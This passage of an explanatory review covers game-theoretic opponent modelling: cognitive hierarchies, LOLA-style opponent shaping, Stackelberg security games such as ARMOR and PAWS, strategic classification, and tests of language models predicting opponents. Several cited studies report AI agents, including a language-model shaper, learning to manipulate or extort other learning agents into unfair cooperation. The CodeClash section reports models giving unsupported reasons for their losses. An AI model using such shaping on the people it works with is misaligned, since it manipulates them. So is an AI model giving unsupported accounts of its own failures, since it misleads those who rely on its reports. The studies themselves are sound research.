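Nothing in the game determines where this should stop. In practice, designers cut the reasoning off at a fixed depth and assume that the lowest level acts in some simple way, such as by habit or at random. As Albrecht and Stone point out, each agent then assumes that it reasons more deeply than its opponent. This cannot be true of both agents. A 50/50 strategy avoids the regress because every response to it does equally well on average, so an opponent gains nothing by predicting it.

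Cognitive hierarchy models relax the assumption. In Colin Camerer and colleagues' 2004 version, a player at level k expects a mixture of opponents from all lower levels. The share of people at each level follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average level. A τ of about 1.5 fitted a large collection of games played by people, which puts 22 percent of people at level 0, 33 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2. A level-2 hider considers only levels 0 and 1, so it expects 40 percent of seekers to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. If level-0 seekers choose randomly between A and B and level-1 seekers look in A, the hider expects the seeker to look in A with probability 0.8, so it hides in B.

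At level 3 the mixture makes a larger difference. A level-3 seeker that allows for the mixture expects some hiders to follow the habit, some to choose at random (since a level-1 hider sees no pattern in random searches) and some to have moved to B. It should still look in B, but it expects to gain only about 0.03 per round, whereas the level-3 seeker in the table was certain of winning. An agent that takes this into account will not risk much on its extra level of reasoning. In tests with artificial players, Harmen de Weerd and colleagues also found no significant benefit from reasoning beyond level 2 in settings that included repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation.

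Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, combine this kind of reasoning with Bayesian beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard description of a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions that do well on average. The interactive version adds possible models of the other agent to the state. A guard robot, for example, would hold beliefs about where an intruder is, what the intruder wants, and where the intruder thinks the robot is.

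To choose an action, the agent solves the decision problem its opponent would face under each candidate model of that opponent. Each of these problems contains the opponent's own candidate models of the agent, which the agent must solve in turn. This continues down to a fixed depth, where the models treat other agents as noise. The agent then works back up, using the solutions at each level to solve the problems above. With ten candidates at each level and three levels down, there are 1,000 problems at the bottom, and the agent must also revise its nested beliefs after every observation.

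The other limitation is that an agent reasoning to a given depth can represent only opponents who reason less deeply. More computing power would not remove this limitation. The receiver in the ultimatum game therefore could not recognise the sender's trick, because it considered only senders that did not model the receiver. Alon and colleagues argue that every scheme of finite nested models has this weakness. Adding a level protects the agent from the previous trick, but the agent remains vulnerable to an opponent who has added two.

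### When the opponent is learning too

So far the opponent's method has stayed fixed, even when its moves changed. If both sides are training, each is also changing the problem that the other is trying to solve. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the adjustable parameters of the agent and its opponent, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected returns. A "naive learner" treats θ₂ as a fixed part of its surroundings and changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁ fastest:

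θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁.

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, meaning the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter in θ₁ changes, and δ is the step size. By the time the agent has taken the step, θ₂ has also changed, so the step may leave the agent worse off. In hide-and-seek, a naive seeker searches A more often while the hider favours A. The hider then shifts towards B, the seeker follows, and the two circle around 50/50 without settling there.

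Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that takes the opponent's next update into account. The agent assumes that the opponent is a naive learner about to change its parameters by Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where η is the opponent's step size. It then tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after that change. For small steps this gives

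θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The last term is new. Its first factor, ∇₂V₁, measures how much the agent gains or loses when the opponent's parameters change. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how the agent's own parameters alter the direction of the opponent's next update. The agent uses their product to find changes to its own behaviour that will lead the opponent to learn something that benefits the agent.

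Hide-and-seek is simple enough to work this out by hand. With p and q again as the probabilities that the seeker and the hider choose A, the seeker's return is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The naive seeker changes p in proportion to 2(2q − 1). The LOLA seeker changes it in proportion to

2(2q − 1) − 8η(2p − 1).

The added part is negative whenever the seeker favours A and positive whenever it favours B, so it pulls the seeker back towards 50/50. Leaning further towards A would win more now, but it would also teach the hider to use B. Foerster and colleagues found that, in their version of the game, pairs of LOLA agents reached the equilibrium 98.8 percent of the time, while pairs of naive learners never did.

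LOLA is better known for its results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both lose 1 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Defecting is always better in a single round, and pairs of naive learners learned to do it almost all the time, averaging −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. They learned tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for naive learners. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A learner does better against this strategy by cooperating more, and LOLA's extra term gives the agent credit for leading its opponent to learn that.

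A LOLA agent also outscored a naive learner when the two played each other, −1.28 to −1.54. Foerster and colleagues then tried a second-order version, which assumes that its opponent is using LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA agent it scored −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that another ordinary LOLA agent would have scored. As in hide-and-seek, the extra level of modelling did not help, although this was one game and one family of learning rules.

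LOLA requires the agent to know its opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which a real adversary would hide. Foerster and colleagues showed that an agent can estimate the parameters from the opponent's actions, but it then cooperates less. In a game where players should leave each other's coins alone, about 80 percent of the coins taken by LOLA agents with access to the true parameters were their own colour, compared with about 60 percent for agents that had to estimate them. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

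LOLA also looks only one update ahead, and it assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA was designed to remove this inconsistency, while another variant, Stable Opponent Shaping, blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

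### Shaping opponents through play alone

Later methods of "opponent shaping", which means steering what another agent learns, need less information about the opponent's inner workings. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) treats a series of matches as one long game. The opponent learns between matches, and the shaper is rewarded for its total score over the series. The shaper can therefore discover by trial and error that an early sacrifice changes what the opponent does later, without having to calculate the opponent's learning update.

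*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this idea to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024, played a series of five 20-round matches. One copy, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every match, and the other, the shaper, updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a count of each outcome so far in the series.

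In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1 point each per round. A trained shaper earned 3.96 and left its opponent with 0.10. It cooperated at first, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In hide-and-seek, the shaper won 0.99 per round out of a maximum of 1. A naive learner given a similar summary of past play did not achieve this, so the advantage did not come from memory alone.

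Shaping can also help both sides. In stag hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing, and hunting hares is safe. Pairs of naive models usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper present, both hunted stags and earned 3.96. These results come from one small model choosing between two one-word actions, so they show that language models can shape each other, but not how easily a current model would be shaped in a negotiation or a market.

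The opponent in that experiment was vulnerable because it updated its parameters. A model with frozen parameters can still adapt to what it has seen within a conversation or match, which researchers call in-context learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this kind of adaptation is enough to make an agent exploitable. They trained small sequence models, which predict and act from the full history of a match, against many random fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. The models learned to identify an unfamiliar opponent and move to the best response within 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues then froze one of these models and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the other player just enough that its best response is to cooperate on unfair terms.

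When they trained two extortionate agents against each other, however, both became more cooperative. Agents also became more cooperative when they spent half their matches against other learners and half against random strategies. Agents that trained only with another learner, or that were told whom they were facing, ended in mutual defection. In the mixed matches, agents had to work out who their opponent was, which made them adaptable. Because each agent could adapt, the other could gain by encouraging it to cooperate.

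Ordinary training does not reliably produce this. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning made language models from several families greedier. Training with a version of Advantage Alignment, a simpler descendant of LOLA, instead produced models that cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors, and held up against agents trained specifically to exploit them. The method makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit the other player when their past interactions have gone well for the agent, and less likely when they have gone badly.

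Another approach uses a search process to find the learning rule. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced DUOS, a network that takes only the agent's own payoffs and match history as input and outputs changes to the agent's policy. They rewarded the network for the agent's total return over 100 matches against copies of itself, naive learners and opponents with fixed habits. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing a DUOS agent ended up cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4 percent. When the agent instead played its final policy unchanged from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so the cooperation came from the way the agent's policy changed over time. Two DUOS agents playing each other cooperated in 99.8 percent of their final rounds.

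*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method that targets the opponent's beliefs rather than its parameters, which makes it similar to the false pattern in the ultimatum game. The method improved results in controlled games with partly shared interests but was sensitive to technical settings in more complex games with hidden roles.

A shaper can do badly against another shaper. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but both get the worst result if neither swerves. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the M-FOS agents had trained only against naive learners and had learned to go straight and wait for the opponent to swerve. DUOS agents did not swerve, and the two mostly crashed.

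## How do defenders plan against attackers who study their defences?

Airport police and park rangers draw up patrol plans in advance and can rarely adjust them to each move an attacker makes. Attackers can watch the patrols for weeks before deciding where to strike. Researchers model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and plays a best response. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with too few guards to cover every target, and the follower is the attacker.

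The defender usually commits to a mixed strategy, which randomizes the patrols. As *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) explains, an attacker who watches the defender can learn how often a patrol visits each target, but not whether it will be there at a particular hour.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 3 and 1 to an attacker. The attacker can strike only one and gains nothing if the guard is there. If the guard is at the more valuable target with probability c, the attacker gains 3(1 − c) on average by striking it and c on average by striking the other. The attacker knows c and strikes the target with the higher average gain.

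| Guard's plan | Gain at the richer target | Gain at the poorer target | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the richer target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time at each | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three quarters of the time at the richer target | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Raising c lowers the first gain and raises the second, so the defender does best where the two are equal, which is when 3(1 − c) = c, or c = 3/4.

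Suppose the police plan from crime figures. Their guard has been splitting the time evenly, and every past attack hit the richer target, where attackers expected to gain 1.5, compared with 0.5 at the poorer one. If the police then always post the guard at the richer target, expecting attackers to gain nothing, attackers move to the poorer target and gain 1. A year later, the figures show attacks only there, and moving the guard to match leaves the richer target open, which gives attackers 3. Attack statistics record how attackers responded to the defence in place at the time, so they do not predict attacks under a new one. They may not even show which target attackers value more, because at c = 3/4 attackers expect the same gain from either target and the record could contain any mixture of attacks on the two.

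The daily draw has to stay secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that randomising helps only because the attacker responds to the probabilities, not the current draw. If an informant revealed the guard's position every morning, the attacker would gain 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. The defender would then do better by always guarding the richer target.

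### When being watched helps the defender

If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, the two-target game is zero-sum, and the three-quarters plan is also the defender's equilibrium strategy when both sides choose at once. Being watched then does not hurt the defender. In games that are not zero-sum, a defender can even benefit from being watched. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a small game like the one below, where the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

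| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader earns 1 more from playing up than down, whatever the follower does. If both choose at once, the follower therefore expects up and plays left, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader commits to playing up half the time and down half the time, the follower averages 0.5 from left and 1 from right. It therefore plays right, and the leader averages 3.5.

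Once the follower has settled on right, the leader would earn even more by always playing up, so the follower needs a reason to believe the leader will keep its commitment. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the standard answer is that the attacker (the follower) watches the defender (the leader) over a long period, so the defender can build a reputation for playing a particular mixture of actions.

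Some attackers don't study the defences before they strike. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) warns that outside zero-sum games, the usual Stackelberg solution is appropriate only if the attacker does surveillance. But the defender often doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the best plan to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy for simultaneous play if the attacker can hit only one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of the group. This no longer holds in many games where the attacker can hit several targets at once, so the defender has to estimate how likely the attacker is to be watching.

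### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November they also used it to assign dog teams to the eight terminals. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police had run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, so anyone who watched long enough could have predicted the next one.

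ARMOR's model contained several types of attacker, such as terrorists and smugglers, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. Security experts helped set the payoffs, which depended on the damage an attack by a given road could do and on the chance that a checkpoint there would catch the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. The model assumed that each type knew exactly how likely the police were to choose each set of checkpoints, and that it took the option with the highest payoff, which could be to stay away. ARMOR calculated the probabilities that gave the police the highest average payoff against these responses, then drew a schedule from them. Pita and colleagues describe a case with two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, where C matters much less than the others. A likely plan would cover A and B 70 percent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 percent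 of the time.

Allowing for several types of attacker makes the calculation much harder. An older method merges the types into one opponent, and each of that opponent's strategies specifies what every type does. Four types choosing among eight terminals therefore produce 8^4 = 4,096 strategies. ARMOR's algorithm treated the types separately and solved such problems within 80 seconds, while the older method could not solve problems with more than two types in 20 minutes.

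The police could override the schedule, for instance after a tip-off about a road, and the program warned them if a change departed sharply from its plan. Taylor and colleagues report that the police did not change the schedules.

In the model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport's terminals better than six that were equally likely to go to any terminal. But this comparison assumed the same payoffs and perfectly rational attackers that ARMOR had optimised against. Under those assumptions, ARMOR could not have done worse with an equal number of dogs, and the size of its advantage is meaningful only if the payoffs are right. Taylor and colleagues caution that such models can be quite sensitive to errors in the payoffs, although the checkpoint plans hardly changed when they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks.

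Laboratory experiments tested the assumptions about attackers. Volunteers played a game in which they earned money for stealing treasure from pirates, whose guard schedule stood in for the airport's. ARMOR's schedules did better than guarding every target with equal probability in every condition, including when the volunteers could not see the defence. These experiments are better evidence because the volunteers were free to behave irrationally, but they may not choose as a terrorist would.

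There is little field evidence of how well ARMOR works. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at the checkpoints, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". Nobody knows how many weapons got past, and the airport's wider arrest statistics were too sensitive to share with researchers. The police had also received a larger budget and were running several checkpoints a day instead of one, which might explain any improvement. Even complete figures would be hard to interpret, because a rise in gun finds could mean better-placed checkpoints or more guns, and a fall could mean that attackers had given up or found a way through. Some of the drivers caught with guns had probably never studied the checkpoints, so catching them is weak evidence that ARMOR works against attackers who have. Switching ARMOR on and off on different days would be a cleaner test, but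 Taylor and colleagues consider it impractical at best and unethical at worst.

The strongest argument for ARMOR is that it replaced a predictable rota, but random scheduling alone would have fixed that. The field data cannot show whether ARMOR's particular weights worked better than a sensible guess would have.

### PAWS and imperfect attackers

Poachers strike far more often than terrorists, so defenders can learn from their behaviour. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) plans ranger patrols against poachers who set snares. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) describe this planning in *PAWS* as a repeated Stackelberg game. The program divides a park into one-square-kilometre cells, and cells with more animals are worth more to poachers. Every few months, PAWS uses the latest patrol records to set up a new game and compute a new random mixture of routes.

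In the first trials, in 2014, one suggested route in Uganda crossed a body of water, and one in Malaysia required a climb that the patrollers found extremely difficult. The developers then added a map of ridges, streams and other natural paths, which animals and poachers also use.

Fang and colleagues say PAWS was the first deployed security game to drop the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker. People do not calculate expected gains exactly. They misjudge the odds, and may be drawn to a rich target even when it is well guarded. PAWS used a model called SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), which had predicted people's choices better than its rivals in laboratory experiments. For each target i, it takes the guard's coverage cᵢ, the attacker's reward Rᵢ and the penalty for being caught Pᵢ. The probability of an attack on i is proportional to

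exp(w₁cᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ),

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from data on past attacks.

In the two-target example, suppose the weights are −2 for coverage and 1 for reward, with no penalty. Under the three-quarters plan, the richer target scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the poorer one 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the attacker picks the richer target 73 percent of the time. The best plan against this attacker is to always guard the richer target, although that was a mistake against a rational attacker. Both targets then score 1, so the attacker picks each half the time and gains only 0.5 on average.

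The danger is that the model may be wrong. An attacker who is more rational than the weights imply will go to the unguarded target every time and gain 1, whereas the three-quarters plan would have held any attacker to 0.75. An attacker could also cause the error deliberately. Both targets yield 0.75 under the three-quarters plan, so the attacker can choose the richer one 73 percent of the time without losing anything. Once the defender has fitted the model to those choices and stationed the guard there permanently, the attacker strikes the other target. The hider's fake habit in hide-and-seek works the same way. A lone poacher is unlikely to go to such trouble, but an organised group that expects to be there for years might.

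*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) raises a more general objection to game-theoretic methods. These methods normally assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, but adversaries in security tend to conceal information. The paper instead treats the adversary's decision as uncertain and has the defender average over the possibilities.

PAWS handles uncertain payoffs more cautiously, with a rule called minimax regret. The defender considers every plausible set of payoffs and compares each plan with the best plan for that set, then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. For instance, if the richer of the two targets might be worth anything from 2 to 4, the guard should spend about 77 percent of the time there. The attacker then gains at most about 0.11 more than under the ideal plan, provided the true value lies within that range.

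### Did patrols reduce poaching?

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) stress that a recorded snare is certain evidence of poaching, but that rangers may have missed something where they recorded nothing. They also note that an early one-month trial of poaching predictions was inconclusive because it had no control group.

They ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them by predicted risk, and sent the rangers in without telling them the predictions. The table shows the number of patrolled one-kilometre cells where rangers found signs of poaching.

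| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls | Srepok |
|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 | 21 of 64 |
| Medium | 12 of 55 | 7 of 65 |
| Low | 3 of 23 | None |

The Srepok result is easier to interpret because patrol effort was similar across the three risk groups, and the differences between groups were larger than in Murchison Falls. In Murchison Falls, the rangers covered about 5 km per cell in the high-risk areas and 2.5 km in the low-risk ones, so they had more chance of finding snares where the model predicted them. Per kilometre patrolled, they found poaching in slightly more medium-risk cells than high-risk ones. That measure is slightly biased against the high-risk areas, because a second pass through a cell already counted cannot raise the total.

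Rangers in Srepok also removed over 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month. That presumably saved many animals. But the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, so better predictions may not be the only reason for the increase.

These tests show that the model could find poaching in places where rangers seldom went, but not what happens once rangers start going there regularly, which is the problem the two-target example raises. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) examined this in records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. More patrolling in a cell in one period made poaching there less likely in the next. However, more patrolling in neighbouring cells made it more likely, which suggests that some poachers had moved from those cells to ones nearby.

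Most earlier studies had found no strong evidence of deterrence. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) attributes this partly to a failure to separate past patrols from current ones. Past patrols may scare poachers away, but current patrols find more of the snares that are there. Since rangers often return to the same places, the second effect can hide the first. Conservationists usually look for deterrence by plotting the number of offences found per unit of patrol effort against the amount of effort and checking for a decline. In *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018) tested such plots on simulated poachers and patrols, where the true level of deterrence was known, and found that the plots did not reliably reveal it.

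By 2020, teams had tested PAWS in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) describes a partnership with Microsoft and SMART, a monitoring tool that rangers already used, which was meant to make PAWS available at more than 800 conservation sites. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) still listed the interaction between PAWS's predictions and its game-theoretic planning as something to improve. That interaction matters because each new patrol plan can make the old predictions out of date.

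### Filters that expect to be gamed

Designers of spam filters and admissions rules face the same problem as patrol planners, and the order of moves matters just as much. In *Adversarial classification*, Dalvi and colleagues consider three moves. First, the defender trains a filter on ordinary mail as if nobody were trying to fool it. Next, the spammer, who knows the filter, finds the cheapest changes that will get each message through, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. Finally, the defender adjusts the filter, assuming the spammer has followed this strategy.

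To adapt, the filter works backwards. For an innocent-looking message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages x that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x with A(x) = x′,

where A(x) is what the spammer makes of x. It then compares the total with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote x′. This is how the filter recovered fully from the spammer's added words. It recovered less well when the spammer swapped words for synonyms, still missing 164 of the 481 spams. With added words, the adapted filter also stopped blocking the two legitimate messages that the plain one had blocked. Undisguised spam had become rare, so a message that looked like obvious spam was more likely to be genuine.

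*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, and studies attackers who have to reverse-engineer a classifier.

*Strategic Classification*, by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, has the Jury publish a classifier before the Contestant responds, just as the defender moves first in a Stackelberg security game. The Jury relies on the fact that the Contestant must give something up to change its features, rather than on a random draw like the airport police's.

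Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that predicts applicants' success from the number of books in their homes. Parents can exploit this by buying an attic full of unread books. Suppose the school wants children whose homes already had at least 50 books, and families will buy up to 20 more to get a child in. The school should then set the bar at 70. Every family that started with 50 or more can reach it, and nobody else will find it worthwhile. The school makes the right decisions, but families with 50 to 69 books have to buy some that they may never read, and the Jury's score doesn't count that expense.

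This works for what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs, where the cost of moving from x to y is max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, with c₁ depending only on the starting point and c₂ only on the destination. For such costs, they give an efficient algorithm that, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any published rule could achieve. It only has to find the right threshold. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, can be hard. It can take more than polynomial time unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, and computer scientists believe they are different.

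Hardt and colleagues argue that a school or bank that wants to keep its rule secret may not be able to, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They also tested whether a published rule would still work if its designers misjudged how much each change to a review would hurt a spammer, using 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed, for example, that removing a link would hurt a spammer a lot and adding words very little, then simulated spammers for whom these effects were somewhat different. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. But all the spammers who responded to the rule were simulated, and they could change only the 15 features covered by the researchers' assumptions.

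## How well do language models predict and answer their opponents?

A language model's win rate is a poor measure of how well it understands its opponents. To win by anticipating an opponent, a model has to predict the opponent's move, choose the right reply to the predicted move, and carry out that reply well enough to score, which may also require speed or working code. A model can be good at one of these steps and bad at another, and it can also win without predicting anything.

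In hide-and-seek, the accuracy of a seeker's prediction is only loosely related to whether its reply is right. Suppose the hider will choose A with probability 0.6. A seeker who estimates 0.95 is badly wrong but still looks in A, which is the right reply. If the true probability is 0.52 and the seeker estimates 0.48, the estimate is very close but the reply is wrong, though this lowers the seeker's expected payoff by only 0.08 per round. Against some opponents, a seeker needs no estimate. A "win-stay, lose-shift" hider stays where it is after escaping and moves after the seeker finds it. A seeker who alternates between A and B will find this hider in every round after the first.

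### Playing against programs with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues used hide-and-seek to measure prediction, reply and payoff separately. Language models played against six programs, as both seeker and hider, and each pairing lasted 20 matches of 50 rounds. Each model received the rules, its role and the results of earlier rounds, but not the identity of the program it faced. Match scores could range from −50 to 50. A random player's average over 20 matches would usually fall within about 3 points of 0.

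Three of the programs follow simple rules. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, one favours whichever place has paid off better so far, and one plays win-stay, lose-shift. The other three predict the model's choices using different levels of reasoning. The level-0 program estimates how often the model chooses each place. The level-1 program assumes that the model is making such estimates too, and the level-2 program allows for both possibilities. Because Xie and colleagues ran these programs, they could look up what each program predicted the model would do in any round, and how likely the program was to choose A.

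The table shows average points per match for two small open models playing as hider. Xie and colleagues trained the second with reinforcement learning on matches against all six programs.

| Hider | Against win-stay, lose-shift | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 28.6 | −6.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 33.9 | −4.3 | −3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 30.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 |
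| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 33.4 | −2.2 | 0.5 |

Both models won easily against the simple rule but did no better than chance against the programs that modeled them. Larger models could do worse. Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 out of 50 in all 20 matches against win-stay, lose-shift, but averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider against the level-2 program. The 3-billion-parameter version lost less, averaging −4.9 and −11.1. Since a random player would have averaged 0, the level-2 program must have exploited a pattern in the larger model's choices.

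Training against the programs did not prepare Qwen2.5-7B for a different kind of adaptive opponent. When the trained model played GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, it averaged −8.6 as seeker and −17.5 as hider.

Xie and colleagues also asked models to name the opponent's likely strategy, predict its next move and state the best reply before choosing. Against the level-2 program, this raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points per match as hider and by 1.7 as seeker, though the smaller gain could be luck. The same format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 26.8 points per match as seeker against win-stay, lose-shift, so making a model spell out its view of the opponent can also harm play that was working.

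### Good replies to bad predictions

The models failed at different steps. In one run, Qwen2.5-7B stated both a prediction and what it took to be the best reply. As hider, its reply fitted its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions. As seeker, its reply fitted in only 394, worse than tossing a coin. After one form of reinforcement learning, more than 99 percent of its replies fitted its predictions, but the predictions were less accurate than answering "50 percent" every time.

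Better play did not require better predictions either. Xie and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good replies. Against the level-2 program, one version's score rose from −13.5 to 2.3 points per match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Another version also improved in both roles, but its estimates of the opponent's next move were typically off by 36 percentage points, while always answering 50 percent would have been off by 23. That check covered only six short matches.

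GPT-5.4 had no trouble with replies. In a test on recorded matches, all 54 of its choices fitted its own predictions, and this held for three different ways of asking. To find out where its predictions went wrong, Xie and colleagues gave it different amounts of information about the opponent:

- Given the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the next move almost perfectly (within 0.001) in 52 of 54 decisions.
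- Given only the opponent's current belief, meaning how likely the opponent thought the model was to choose A, it made the best choice in 52 of 54 decisions. When it had to rely on its own estimate of that belief, it did so in 36.
- Given only the history of play, it estimated the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant answer of 50 percent would have. Its typical error was 16 percentage points, against 11 for the constant.

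GPT-5.4 also did worse when it received beliefs copied from other matches, so it benefited from the content of the beliefs and not just their presence in the prompt. This is modest evidence of skill, because a hider who is told where the seeker expects it to hide only has to choose the other place.

The histories contained enough information for better predictions than GPT-5.4 made. Xie and colleagues trained a predictor on other matches and gave it the same moves as GPT-5.4. Its typical error in forecasting the opponent's next move was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4. The predictor had an advantage because its training included many matches against the same programs. But an agent that meets a new opponent has only the history, and GPT-5.4 made poor use of it.

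Qwen2.5-7B had the same problem on a smaller scale. After training on the programs' true probabilities, its typical error was 11 percentage points when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, and 23 when it didn't. Leaving the description out of half the training examples somewhat improved predictions of the level-1 and level-2 programs but worsened those of the level-0 program.

### Tournaments between programs written by models

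An agent in business or security will often have more to work with than a few seconds and a list of past moves, and may be able to study records, write software and test it. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) runs tournaments that give language models similar opportunities. Two models each write a program to play a game, such as poker, a tank battle, or Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. After the programs play, both models receive the logs, and each may revise its code in up to 30 steps before the next round. The only memory a model keeps between rounds is what it has written in its own files.

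Eight models from 2025 played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds in six games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall and won 69.9 percent of its tournaments, but it ranked fourth in poker, where GPT-5 was best.

Yang and colleagues found that models rarely recovered from a defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 percent of all rounds, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. After five straight losses, it won less than 15 percent of rounds, and every other model won less than 10 percent. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models cannot revise a failing strategy or adapt to their opponents.

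Almost the same numbers can arise without any change in how a model plays. Suppose a model wins 90 percent of rounds against three quarters of its rivals and 10 percent against the rest, and nobody revises a program. It wins 70 percent of rounds overall. But most of its losses are to the strong rivals, so after a loss it wins the next round only 30 percent of the time, and after five losses only about 10 percent. The recovery figures therefore don't show that a defeat makes a model play worse. They do suggest that losers seldom learned more from a round than winners did, even though both could rewrite their code after each round.

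The way the models used the logs helps explain this. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each revision had any basis in what the model had seen, and it agreed with human annotators about 90 percent of the time. Every model outside the Claude family made unsupported revisions in more than 65 percent of rounds. Models often read the first few lines of a log and then gave a reason for their loss. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such unsupported claims in 46 percent of rounds. It tested its changes in 56 percent of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20 percent. o3 still came third overall, so a model could do well in these tournaments without studying its opponent much.

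Automatic testing may partly make up for the checking that models in CodeClash often skipped. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* used a language model to evolve Core War programs against a growing set of rivals, and the programs became more robust over the rounds. An evolutionary search does this checking by keeping the variants that win.

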